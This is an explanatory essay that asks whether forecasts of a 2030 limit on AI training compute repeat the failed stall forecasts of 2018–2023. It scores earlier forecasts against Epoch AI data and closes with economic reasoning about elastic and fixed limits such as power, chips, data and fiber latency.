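# Do arguments for a 2030 limit on AI compute repeat the failed forecasts of 2018–2023?

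## What a forecast of a compute limit claims

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. That is a billionfold increase in under thirteen years, and most of it came from larger machines. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the biggest installations now hold more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Developers pay for them because larger scale has improved their models. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for about two-thirds of language models' performance gains over the decade to 2024.

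Since 2018, some analysts have made stall forecasts, which are predictions that growth in AI compute must soon slow sharply or stop. Those published between 2018 and 2023 were based mostly on cost. The newer ones, called compute-wall arguments, include a specific limit and a date, usually 2028 to 2030. They are based on electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and construction times, as well as capital.

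### Units

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses the petaFLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP. Older papers often use the petaFLOP/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A modern AI chip would do roughly that much in a day at its peak speed, but chips run well below peak during training. Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days.

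A compute stock is all the AI chips that a company or the world has installed, measured by their combined speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts every other chip to this unit by its peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Training compute is a total number of operations, so comparing it with a stock, which is a speed, requires knowing how long the training run lasts.

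Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. If it grows by a factor g each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Epoch AI gives 4.4 as the yearly factor for training compute since 2010, hence a doubling every 5.6 months. (The regression table on the same page has 4.7, so the second digit deserves little trust.)

Price-performance is how much computation one dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 1.35-fold a year (90% interval 1.25 to 1.47), doubling about every 28 months. Every forecast of a stall starts from the gap between this rate and the 4.4-fold annual growth in compute. Better chips account for a small part of that growth, and developers have had to get the rest from other sources.

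### The growth identity

A run's training compute is the combined speed of the chips working on it, multiplied by the length of the run. That speed depends in turn on how much money the developer has put into chips, how much speed a dollar buys, and what part of the chips the developer gives to this one run. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in the share of chips given to one run × growth in run length

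In an example with round numbers, a developer doubles its spending in one year (2), a dollar buys 30% more computing speed (1.3), the share of chips given to the largest run rises by a tenth (1.1), and the run lasts 40% longer (1.4). Multiplied together, these factors increase the largest run's compute by a factor of 4.0. If run length then stops growing, the factor falls to 2.9. If the share also stops growing, it falls to 2.6. If spending stops growing too, only the 1.3 from better chips remains.

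"Spending" here means the money invested in the chips in use or, for a developer that rents, the yearly bill. A flat yearly budget for new chips is a milder condition than flat spending, because new chips add to the existing stock. Suppose a developer's purchases of computing speed had been growing 2.6-fold a year and its budget for new chips then stopped growing. If it retired no chips, its total computing speed would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with growth slowing towards 1.3-fold a year.

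Epoch AI has measured a slightly different breakdown for the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per run 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Chip speed times chip number covers the first three terms of the identity. Epoch AI's three growth factors multiply to about 3.6, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2. Epoch AI attributes the difference to models with some figures missing. Both breakdowns leave out utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data, so the omission is small.

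Two of the four terms can supply only one-time gains, which end once the slack is used up. One is the share of chips given to a single run, which cannot pass 100%. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The figures for two smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 23% and 12%. Raising the share from a tenth to the whole would multiply a run's compute by ten. That would sustain fourfold annual growth for 20 months, and it would leave no chips for the experiments developers use to decide what to train.

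The limit on the length of a training run is less strict. Developers who wait can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length, a run achieves less than a shorter one that starts later. Epoch AI estimates this length at about nine months. Training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects frontier training runs (those at or near the largest scale of their time) to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. After that, keeping training compute growing at the same rate would take more chips per run.

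Price-performance changes slowly, so the longer-term dispute is mostly about spending and whether the necessary inputs will be available to buy.

### OpenAI's analysis of 2018

The debate goes back to an OpenAI blog post of 16 May 2018, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), which later writers usually cite as *AI and Compute*. It estimated the compute used to train 15 systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. AlexNet's developers, for example, trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second. Running at a third of their combined peak for five and a half days, the cards would perform 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that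 DeepMind published in October 2017, was at the other end of the chart. It used around 1,800 petaFLOP/s-days, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, or a little over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

Over five years this is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about elevenfold growth a year (OpenAI rounds it to ten). Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over those five years. AI Impacts quotes the first version of the post, which gave 3.5 months, and some early replies use that figure.

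OpenAI's endpoint now looks doubtful, because Epoch AI's table currently lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 240 times below OpenAI's value. The growth rate holds up better than the headline figure. Also in the table, Google's translation system GNMT, of September 2016, used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is again a doubling about every three and a half months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 123 systems and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months among the very large models that began to appear in late 2015. The paper attributes the discrepancy to OpenAI's small sample and to its fitting a single trend line to what the paper treats as two trends.

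OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually stop developers from adding more chips and that physics would stop the chips from improving. But it believed the largest training runs at the time used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". Most neural-network computing also went to running trained models, and companies could use some of those chips for training instead. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years with enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

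If compute grows tenfold a year, a developer's spending would take only a little over five years to rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, or about six years after allowing for cheaper chips. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that this growth cannot go on may mean only that a particular growth rate will end. That is the weakest reading, and it was true of OpenAI's rate, a doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown about 270,000-fold between GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, and Grok 4. On Epoch AI's figures, it grew 1,600-fold in those five years, which is much slower but hardly a stall. Epoch AI dates the slowdown at the frontier to around 2018 and estimates growth since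 then at 4.2-fold a year, but warns that both numbers change with the choice of break date and the treatment of the AlphaGo runs.

A forecaster may also claim that growth will continue at a lower rate, but this is of little use unless the forecaster gives the rate. A stronger claim is that growth will slow to the pace of price-performance, which requires spending, share and run length all to stop growing. The strongest claim is that compute will stop growing altogether. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and nothing else changes, the largest run would stay the same size only if spending fell by about a quarter every year, or if developers could no longer get the better chips.

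It is easy to underestimate how much these claims differ. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and shows the result of five years of growth at different rates. The rate of 2.5 is only an example of slower growth.

| What happens to growth | Yearly factor | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at about the recent rate | 4 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Continues more slowly | 2.5 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
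| Falls to the pace of price-performance | 1.35 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Stops | 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

An argument that rules out the top row leaves the other three open, and they differ by a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI makes this distinction in its May 2026 analysis. It calls the current scaling of compute unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally, but denies that a slowdown would mean a "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would increase the stock of compute for years.

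### Whose compute

The same prediction can be right about one quantity and wrong about another. Most of the early forecasts were about the compute used in the largest training run, while many figures published since then are about the total stock of AI compute held by one company or by the whole world.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute available to OpenAI grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI owns very little of this compute, and a count of chips by owner would miss both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic almost entirely because they rent most of their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The rate at which new capacity is added has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about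 sixfold in 2023.

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI describes a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five, after which their stock can grow only slightly faster than the world's. A slowdown in chip output may therefore take years to affect the leading developers. A single developer's growth can also slow while the world's continues, if that developer runs short of money.

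The largest training run can also grow more slowly than its developer's stock of chips, since the developer may use new chips to serve customers or run experiments. This is hard to check at present because Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. It still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but its records would look the same whether growth had paused since July 2025 or developers had not disclosed larger runs.

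Do the arguments for a limit around 2030 repeat the earlier forecasts' mistake of treating as fixed something that money and time can change? Or are they a different kind of argument, because yearly spending on AI chips and data centers is already nearing $1 trillion, and the power supply and chip factories needed for the next tenfold increase may take longer to build than the forecasts allow?

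## What the forecasts of 2018–2023 said and how they turned out

Most of the early stall forecasts were based on how long anyone could pay for the growth rate in OpenAI's 2018 post, which had training compute doubling about every three and a half months. They correctly predicted that this rate would not last, but several also wrongly predicted that AI progress would soon depend less on compute.

### Carey's sum

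Carey needed to know what the largest experiment cost in 2018, how fast that cost was rising, and the most anyone would pay. He took AlphaGo Zero as the largest and put its cost at about $10 million, including trial runs. The evidence for this figure was thin. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had mentioned hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the chips at Google's public price would also have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that.

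Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Meanwhile, the price of a given amount of computation was falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. The cost of the largest run grows at the difference between the two rates. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year:

growth in cost = 1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95 if prices fall slowly

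growth in cost = 1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78 if prices fall fast

Cost therefore rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 because, in his footnote's formula, he uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The error moves his dates by only a few months.

He assumed that a company would pay at most $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He assumed that the US government would pay at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak. Specialized chips might also make computation 1,000 times cheaper than the ordinary trend would, which would add a few more years.

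| Ceiling on one experiment | Growth from $10 million | Carey's time | With the formula corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (company) | 2,000-fold | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| $200 billion (US government) | 20,000-fold | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, computation 1,000 times cheaper | 20 million-fold | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Carey therefore concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years from July 2018. Companies would become unable to keep up with it in 2022 or early 2023 and the government by mid-2024, and it would end by 2028 at the latest. He called these figures upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner. He thought that after the trend ended, compute might again grow at the pace of Moore's law, and the largest experiments would keep growing slowly.

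The bound held, but not because spending reached the ceilings. Training compute stopped growing at OpenAI's rate around 2018, when the largest runs cost about a two-thousandth of what Carey thought a company could pay. The company ceiling has also risen since then. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. That sum buys equipment for years of work rather than one run, but it is more than the entire research budget of either Amazon or Google in 2017.

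### Diminishing returns

Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he last revised in February 2019, treated OpenAI's data as a reason to expect very capable AI later, though many readers had drawn the opposite conclusion. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realized, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they realized, and the growth was also harder to sustain. He pointed out that when research spending rises quickly in other fields, such as drug development, observers usually take it as a bad sign. He relied on Carey for the limit itself. Barring major changes, he expected progress to slow "pretty soon" and to leave people underwhelmed by how far AI had come.

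Garfinkel's point about past returns is sound, but his forecast also required compute growth to fall enough to slow progress. Growth did fall, from about elevenfold a year to about fourfold. Yet in 2023, according to The Decoder's report on the Stanford AI Index, AI systems reached human performance on many of the main benchmarks, from reading comprehension to visual thinking. This is evidence against a slowdown, though benchmarks are a rough measure of progress. Whether people were underwhelmed is too vague to score.

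Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure the returns directly in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They began with the minimum compute that training requires in theory. Deep learning works well when a model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows at least with the square of the number of examples. At best, prediction error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute.

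In practice, reducing error took far more compute. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers and compared error rates with the compute used. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much compute. The exponent was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, machine translation and recognizing names in text. At an exponent of 50, no one could ever afford to halve the error by scale alone.

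They also noted that the extra compute came mostly from using more chips. AlexNet's developers had used two, and in 2019 the developers of NoisyStudent, another image classifier, used about 1,000 for about as long. Chips were improving only slowly, so costs rose nearly as fast as compute. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along these lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". *The computational limits of deep learning*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, where Thompson works, says the field must either get more performance without more computing power or let performance stagnate.

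Developers bought more computing power. The 1,600-fold growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 began only two months before the paper came out. Thompson and colleagues gave no date, so the time elapsed does not strictly refute them, but six years is a long time for a change they described as happening "rapidly".

Their estimates help to explain why slower growth in compute did not bring stagnation. In one version of the ImageNet analysis, three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If that held at the frontier, which they doubted, halving the error would take about two years with compute growing tenfold a year, about three with fourfold growth, and about eight with no growth. Slowing from tenfold to fourfold growth would therefore add about a year, far less than the roughly six years added if growth stopped.

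The paper also does not estimate the value of a lower error rate. A developer can use the exponent of nine to work out how much the next improvement will cost, but whether to pay for it depends on what customers will pay for the result. In 2020 there was little revenue to judge that by.

### The apparent stall of 2018–2021

By 2021 the trend seemed to have ended early. A forum post that year, which Sevilla and colleagues discuss, added seven newer models to OpenAI's 15 and concluded that growth had stalled. It found that training GPT-3 had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero 31 months earlier. That is less than one doubling, where OpenAI's trend would have given nine.

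This result depended heavily on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. If Epoch AI's current, lower estimate is right, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A fairer starting point is Google's translation system GNMT, which was among the largest models of its time. By Epoch AI's figure for GNMT, compute grew 48-fold in the 44 months between GNMT and GPT-3, doubling every eight months. So growth continued, but at less than half the old pace.

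Sevilla and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a few outliers dominate any trend fitted to record-setting models. When they left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, compute among record-setters doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, much as it had from 2009 to 2016. Among all the models they classed as large-scale, compute doubled every 3.0 months from September 2015 to December 2017 and every 8.7 months over the next four years. The 8.7-month estimate is based on only 15 models and has an interval of 5.4 to 14.6 months.

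They offered several possible reasons for the slowdown. A global chip shortage began in 2020, and in 2021 graphics chips sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria. Developers also had to learn how to split a model across many machines, which took dedicated engineering teams. Budgets were limited too. OpenAI had $500 million of computing credits from Microsoft, and if that was all it had, no training run could cost more than that. Some companies may also have trained large models without publishing them. None of these is a lasting barrier, since chip shortages end and a company with a promising product can raise more money.

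### CSET's three limits

The fullest of the early forecasts came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that cost, the supply of AI chips and the difficulty of running many chips together would end the growth rate OpenAI had found. They suspected that the slowdown had already begun. OpenAI's trend line projected a training run of 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days by the day GPT-3 was released, but GPT-3 had used about 3,640.

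The cost estimate used the rental price of Google's chips, about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day at full speed. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, or more than $450 million for a single run. In May 2023, the cost of a run would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion. In October 2024 it would pass the Apollo program's yearly cost as a share of GDP, and in June 2026 the entire US GDP. Growing from $450 million to more than $20 trillion takes between 15 and 16 doublings, or a little under four and a half years at 3.4 months per doubling.

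Cheaper chips would barely delay the date when the projected cost of compute passes GDP. Lohn and Musser found that cloud prices had been flat for years and that Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip gave only 5% more standard-precision computing speed per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the projected cost would still pass GDP in May 2027, because compute would double seven times in each two-year period and the lower price would offset only one of those doublings.

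They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, "and certainly well before 2026". It did, and no plausible error in their price estimates would have changed their conclusion. The argument works because the growth rate is so high, and it would be much weaker against growth of fourfold a year.

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument about chip supply. They estimated from sales figures that about 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centers. Assuming that chips last three years, they calculated that by December 2025 a training run on the trend line would occupy every AI chip in data centers for three years. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year. The estimate was probably much too high, as they suspected it might be. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of only 20 million H100s sold up to the end of 2025, and the chips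 of 2021 were slower. Developers still never came near the limit, because their training runs had fallen below the trend line years earlier. The run projected for December 2025 would have needed about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much as Grok 4.

Lohn and Musser thought the third difficulty was arguably the main one. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters from Nvidia and Microsoft, took up 280 chips. The chips have to pass results to one another, and with enough chips this traffic slows training down. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already used. The problem was real, but engineers have made steady progress on it, as the growth in chips per run since 2018 shows.

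Lohn and Musser argued that if progress came more from algorithms and applications, governments should focus on attracting and training researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". They recommended more visas for AI specialists and more spending on AI education. They also wanted the planned US national research resource for AI to offer technical training as well as computing time. They added that compute would keep growing and that the trend would "probably slow rather than end abruptly".

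### The price of GPT-4

The brief also contains an estimate that we can check closely against later events. Lohn and Musser imagined a "GPT-4" with 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. Using equations that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP). That would require 7,600 chips running for a year and cost about $200 million.

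OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, in March 2023, without disclosing its compute. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, estimated that the $100 million OpenAI claimed to have spent would pay for between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on the rental price. Epoch AI's estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder reports an AI Index estimate of $78 million for the computing cost.

| | CSET's "GPT-4" (January 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
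|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost | about $200 million | $78–100 million |
| Parameters | 17.5 trillion | undisclosed; probably well under a tenth of that |

The estimate was about twice the actual compute and 2 to 2.5 times the actual cost, which is good for a model that did not yet exist. The actual design was quite different from the one assumed. Google's Chinchilla model had shown that a smaller model with more training data could beat a larger one, and Lohn estimates that $100 million would have paid for a single model of 370 to 520 billion parameters.

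GPT-4 supports both halves of the verdict on the 2022 brief. OpenAI's old trend line implied a training run about 80 times as large as GPT-4's by March 2023, so growth had clearly fallen below the old rate. But GPT-4 still used over 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, which was less than three years older. Lohn and Musser had worked out the price of the next big step, and it was easily affordable, but they did not expect OpenAI to take it soon. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, its programming tool.

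### A projection that was too low

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) arrived at a later stall when it repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months instead of 3.5. The trend could last about 8 more years if computation gets cheaper slowly, and 12 or 18 with faster price declines and better specialized chips. All three figures follow from Carey's starting cost of $10 million and his ceiling of $200 billion. In the first case, costs rise tenfold every 1.9 years, so the 4.3 tenfold increases needed to reach the ceiling take a little over 8 years.

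Epoch AI gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%, the 12-year case 20% and the 18-year case 5%, and assumed growth would gradually fall back to a doubling about every 20 months. Across 10,000 simulated paths, the median forecast for the largest run in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is six times the median, more than three times the upper end, and enough to reach the lower end of the interval for 2030.

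Epoch AI described these numbers as projections of past trends and denied that they were its best guess, so it would be unfair to call them a failed prediction. They do show that a calculation with a cost ceiling can come out too low even when the growth rate is about right. The question of when growth will end is still open, since eight years from 2022 is 2030.

### Slowing demand

Lohn returned to the subject in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. He looked at models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a single straight trend line with a line that bends. The bent line fitted far better. The odds against the straight line were fifty million to one by one standard criterion, which penalizes the bent line for its extra parameters.

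He thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the success rate on a set of programming problems from 64% to 74%, but a trillion dollars would lift it only to 91%. He also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it was not training a GPT-5.

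His other evidence came from Hugging Face, a website that distributes free models. The two most popular language models there had 110 million and 561 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest, and each had more than 40 million downloads a month. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* concluded that "it seems that demand for the largest models is slowing".

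Growth in training compute did slow, but falling demand is a poor explanation because Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018, when hardly anyone was selling access to large language models. Growth also stayed fast afterward. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 25-fold in 28 months, or fourfold a year.

The download counts were even weaker evidence. The most capable models were not on Hugging Face, as Lohn acknowledged, because their owners sold access to them instead. Small free models are also the ones people can run on their own machines, so their popularity is weak evidence of what a company would pay to use GPT-4.

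### Growth since 2018

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with Grok 4 gives a rough check on growth over the whole period. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, by the figure Carey used, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 came 93 months later and took about 3,100 times as much, which is 11.6 doublings, or one every eight months.

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI's much lower compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero would give a doubling time of 4.8 months, but AlphaGo Zero would then no longer have been one of the largest runs of 2017. GPT-3 is a safer starting point because the estimates of its compute agree closely. The next table covers the 62 months from GPT-3's release to Grok 4's.

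| Growth after GPT-3 | Doublings by July 2025 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| At OpenAI's rate (3.4 months) | 18 | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| What happened (5.8 months) | 11 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| At the pace of price-performance (28 months) | 2 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

Measured in doublings, the outcome was about halfway between the old trend and a stall. Extending OpenAI's trend line from GPT-3 would have given a forecast about 200 or 300 times too high. A forecast that growth would slow immediately to the rate at which chips were getting cheaper would have been too low by a similar factor.

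Other estimates agree fairly well. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that compute doubled every seven months and the cost of the largest runs about every ten. In Carey's calculation, cost doubled roughly every four months. Developers are still nowhere near spending $20 billion on a single training run, mainly because cost has doubled about every ten months rather than every four.

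The table below scores each forecast. "Held fixed" means what the forecaster assumed would not change, whether or not he or she said so.

| Forecast | Claim | Limit cited | Held fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | OpenAI's rate can last at most 3.5–10 years | $20 billion per experiment for a company, $200 billion for a state | Company research budgets of 2017 | Right, but the rate broke at about $10 million a run, far below either ceiling |
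| Garfinkel, 2018–2019 | Progress will slow "pretty soon" | Carey's | The returns on compute | Growth in compute slowed; progress on benchmarks continued |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Progress through more compute is fast becoming unsustainable | Cost of each further cut in error | What a lower error rate is worth | No date given; the largest run grew 1,600-fold in five years |
| Forum post, 2021 | Growth has stalled since 2018 | None (a measurement) | A single estimate for AlphaGo Zero | Growth had slowed; about fourfold a year from GPT-3 on |
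| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | OpenAI's rate will break within 2–3 years; progress will rest more on algorithms and talent | US GDP, chip supply, coordination of many chips | The growth rate itself; methods for linking chips | Right about the rate, wrong about compute |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Six-month doubling most likely lasts about 8 more years | Carey's $200 billion | Carey's ceiling and starting cost | Too low for 2025; end date still open |
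| Lohn, 2023 | Growth is slowing as returns diminish and users prefer smaller models | Cost of training and running large models | The value of better performance | The slowdown dated from about 2018; fourfold growth continued |

### From a slower rate to less compute

Every forecast that OpenAI's growth rate would end was correct, but this was easy to predict because tenfold growth a year will exceed any budget within a decade. Some forecasters also concluded that compute would matter less. That conclusion depends on how fast compute grows afterward, which none of them tried to estimate. Garfinkel said only that progress would slow. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow gradually, but their advice made sense only if it slowed a lot.

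Lohn and Musser compared progress in algorithms with growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. They concluded that algorithms would have to improve much faster to make up for a stall in compute. But compute continued to grow, quadrupling each year, and Epoch AI estimates that scale accounted for most of language models' gains in the decade to 2024.

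Talent and algorithms mattered as well, and the advice to invest in them may have been good for other reasons. GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems on a well-known programming test, and in late 2023 a system that used GPT-4 held the record at 94.4%. Lohn calculated that reaching that score by scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars, and he took this as a sign that ingenuity can beat investment. But the system's developers had found a better way to use a model that someone else had spent $100 million to train. Without GPT-4, their method would have had a much weaker model to work with.

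## When a limit is elastic and when it is fixed

Carey's $20 billion ceiling was a guess about what a company would be willing to pay, while Lohn and Musser guessed how many AI chips factories could make, which they put at 35 million a year. A company can raise its budget within months if it expects to earn the money back, but opening a chip factory takes longer.

A limit is elastic if it moves when buyers pay more, wait longer or use a substitute, and fixed if no plausible price would move it within the forecast period. The same limit can therefore be fixed for a forecast about next year and elastic for a forecast about 2040.

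### Elasticity of supply

Economists measure the response of supply to price with the price elasticity of supply:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

Suppose manufacturers sell 100 large transformers a month at $2 million each, and growing demand pushes the price up by 50%, to $3 million. Within a few months, overtime raises output by 5%, to 105 a month, so the elasticity is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. If the price stays at $3 million for four years, manufacturers open new plants and output reaches 175 a month, 75% above the original level. The elasticity is then 75 ÷ 50, or 1.5. An elasticity of zero would mean that a higher price brings no extra transformers.

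The difference matters most when buyers want a lot more. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, multiplying output by m requires a price m^(1/e) times as high. Doubling output would require a price 1.6 times as high at an elasticity of 1.5, and about 1,000 times as high at 0.1. No one would pay that, so for a buyer who needs twice as much, an elasticity of 0.1 is nearly the same as a fixed limit.

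The short run usually means a few weeks or months and the long run several years, according to the textbook section *What Factors Determine the Price Elasticity of Supply?* Alfred Marshall illustrated the distinction in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with an imagined cattle disease that makes people eat fish instead of meat. If they do so for a year or two, fishermen put old boats back into service and fish becomes more expensive. If people give up meat for good, more of them become fishermen, and boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale. Fish may then become cheaper than before, unless fish stocks start to run out.

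Marshall saw no sharp line between the two periods, because inputs adjust at different speeds. A printing firm could buy presses much faster than the trade could train typesetters. AI chip production has a similar problem. In 2024, Epoch AI described packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as hard to expand quickly because new plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many vendors. Packaging capacity can grow only as fast as the slowest of these inputs.

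Marshall added in a footnote that if demand grows faster than supply can follow, the price can stay high for years, even where steadier growth would have lowered it. This is the usual situation with AI. An industry that can double its capacity in two years has quite elastic supply by ordinary standards. But if demand doubles every six months, buyers will want 16 times as much after two years and find only twice as much for sale.

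Elasticity also depends on who is buying, and where. The textbook section *The Elasticity of Supply* gives the example of oil, whose world output responds little to price, though sellers can easily ship more to Austin, Texas, if more people move there. Electricity is harder to move, so spare capacity nearby matters more. In a model that HEC Paris describes, Texas gets about 40% less new data-center load than Virginia and the Carolinas, yet the rest of its economy loses twice as much output.

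### Four kinds of limit

A budget ceiling rises when the spender expects higher returns. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that if the trend continued, the hardware for one frontier training run would cost $770 billion by 2030. He thought this probably could not happen unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then. That condition matters more than his figure because it allows for the ceiling to rise. Carey set a ceiling without such a condition.

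More spending also expands productive capacity, such as factories and power plants, but only after a delay. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that gas and solar plants take under two years to build and transmission lines about ten. A forecaster who cites limited capacity therefore has to say how long new capacity takes to build, as well as how much exists today.

A finite stock is different because no one can make more of it. The main example in AI is text that people have already written. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Developers can reuse this text, add images and video, or have models generate new text. Whether these substitutes are good enough is a technical question that a higher price for text would not settle.

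Some limits follow from physical laws. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. Epoch AI considered a training run spread over data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each update to the model needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for at most 240 million updates.

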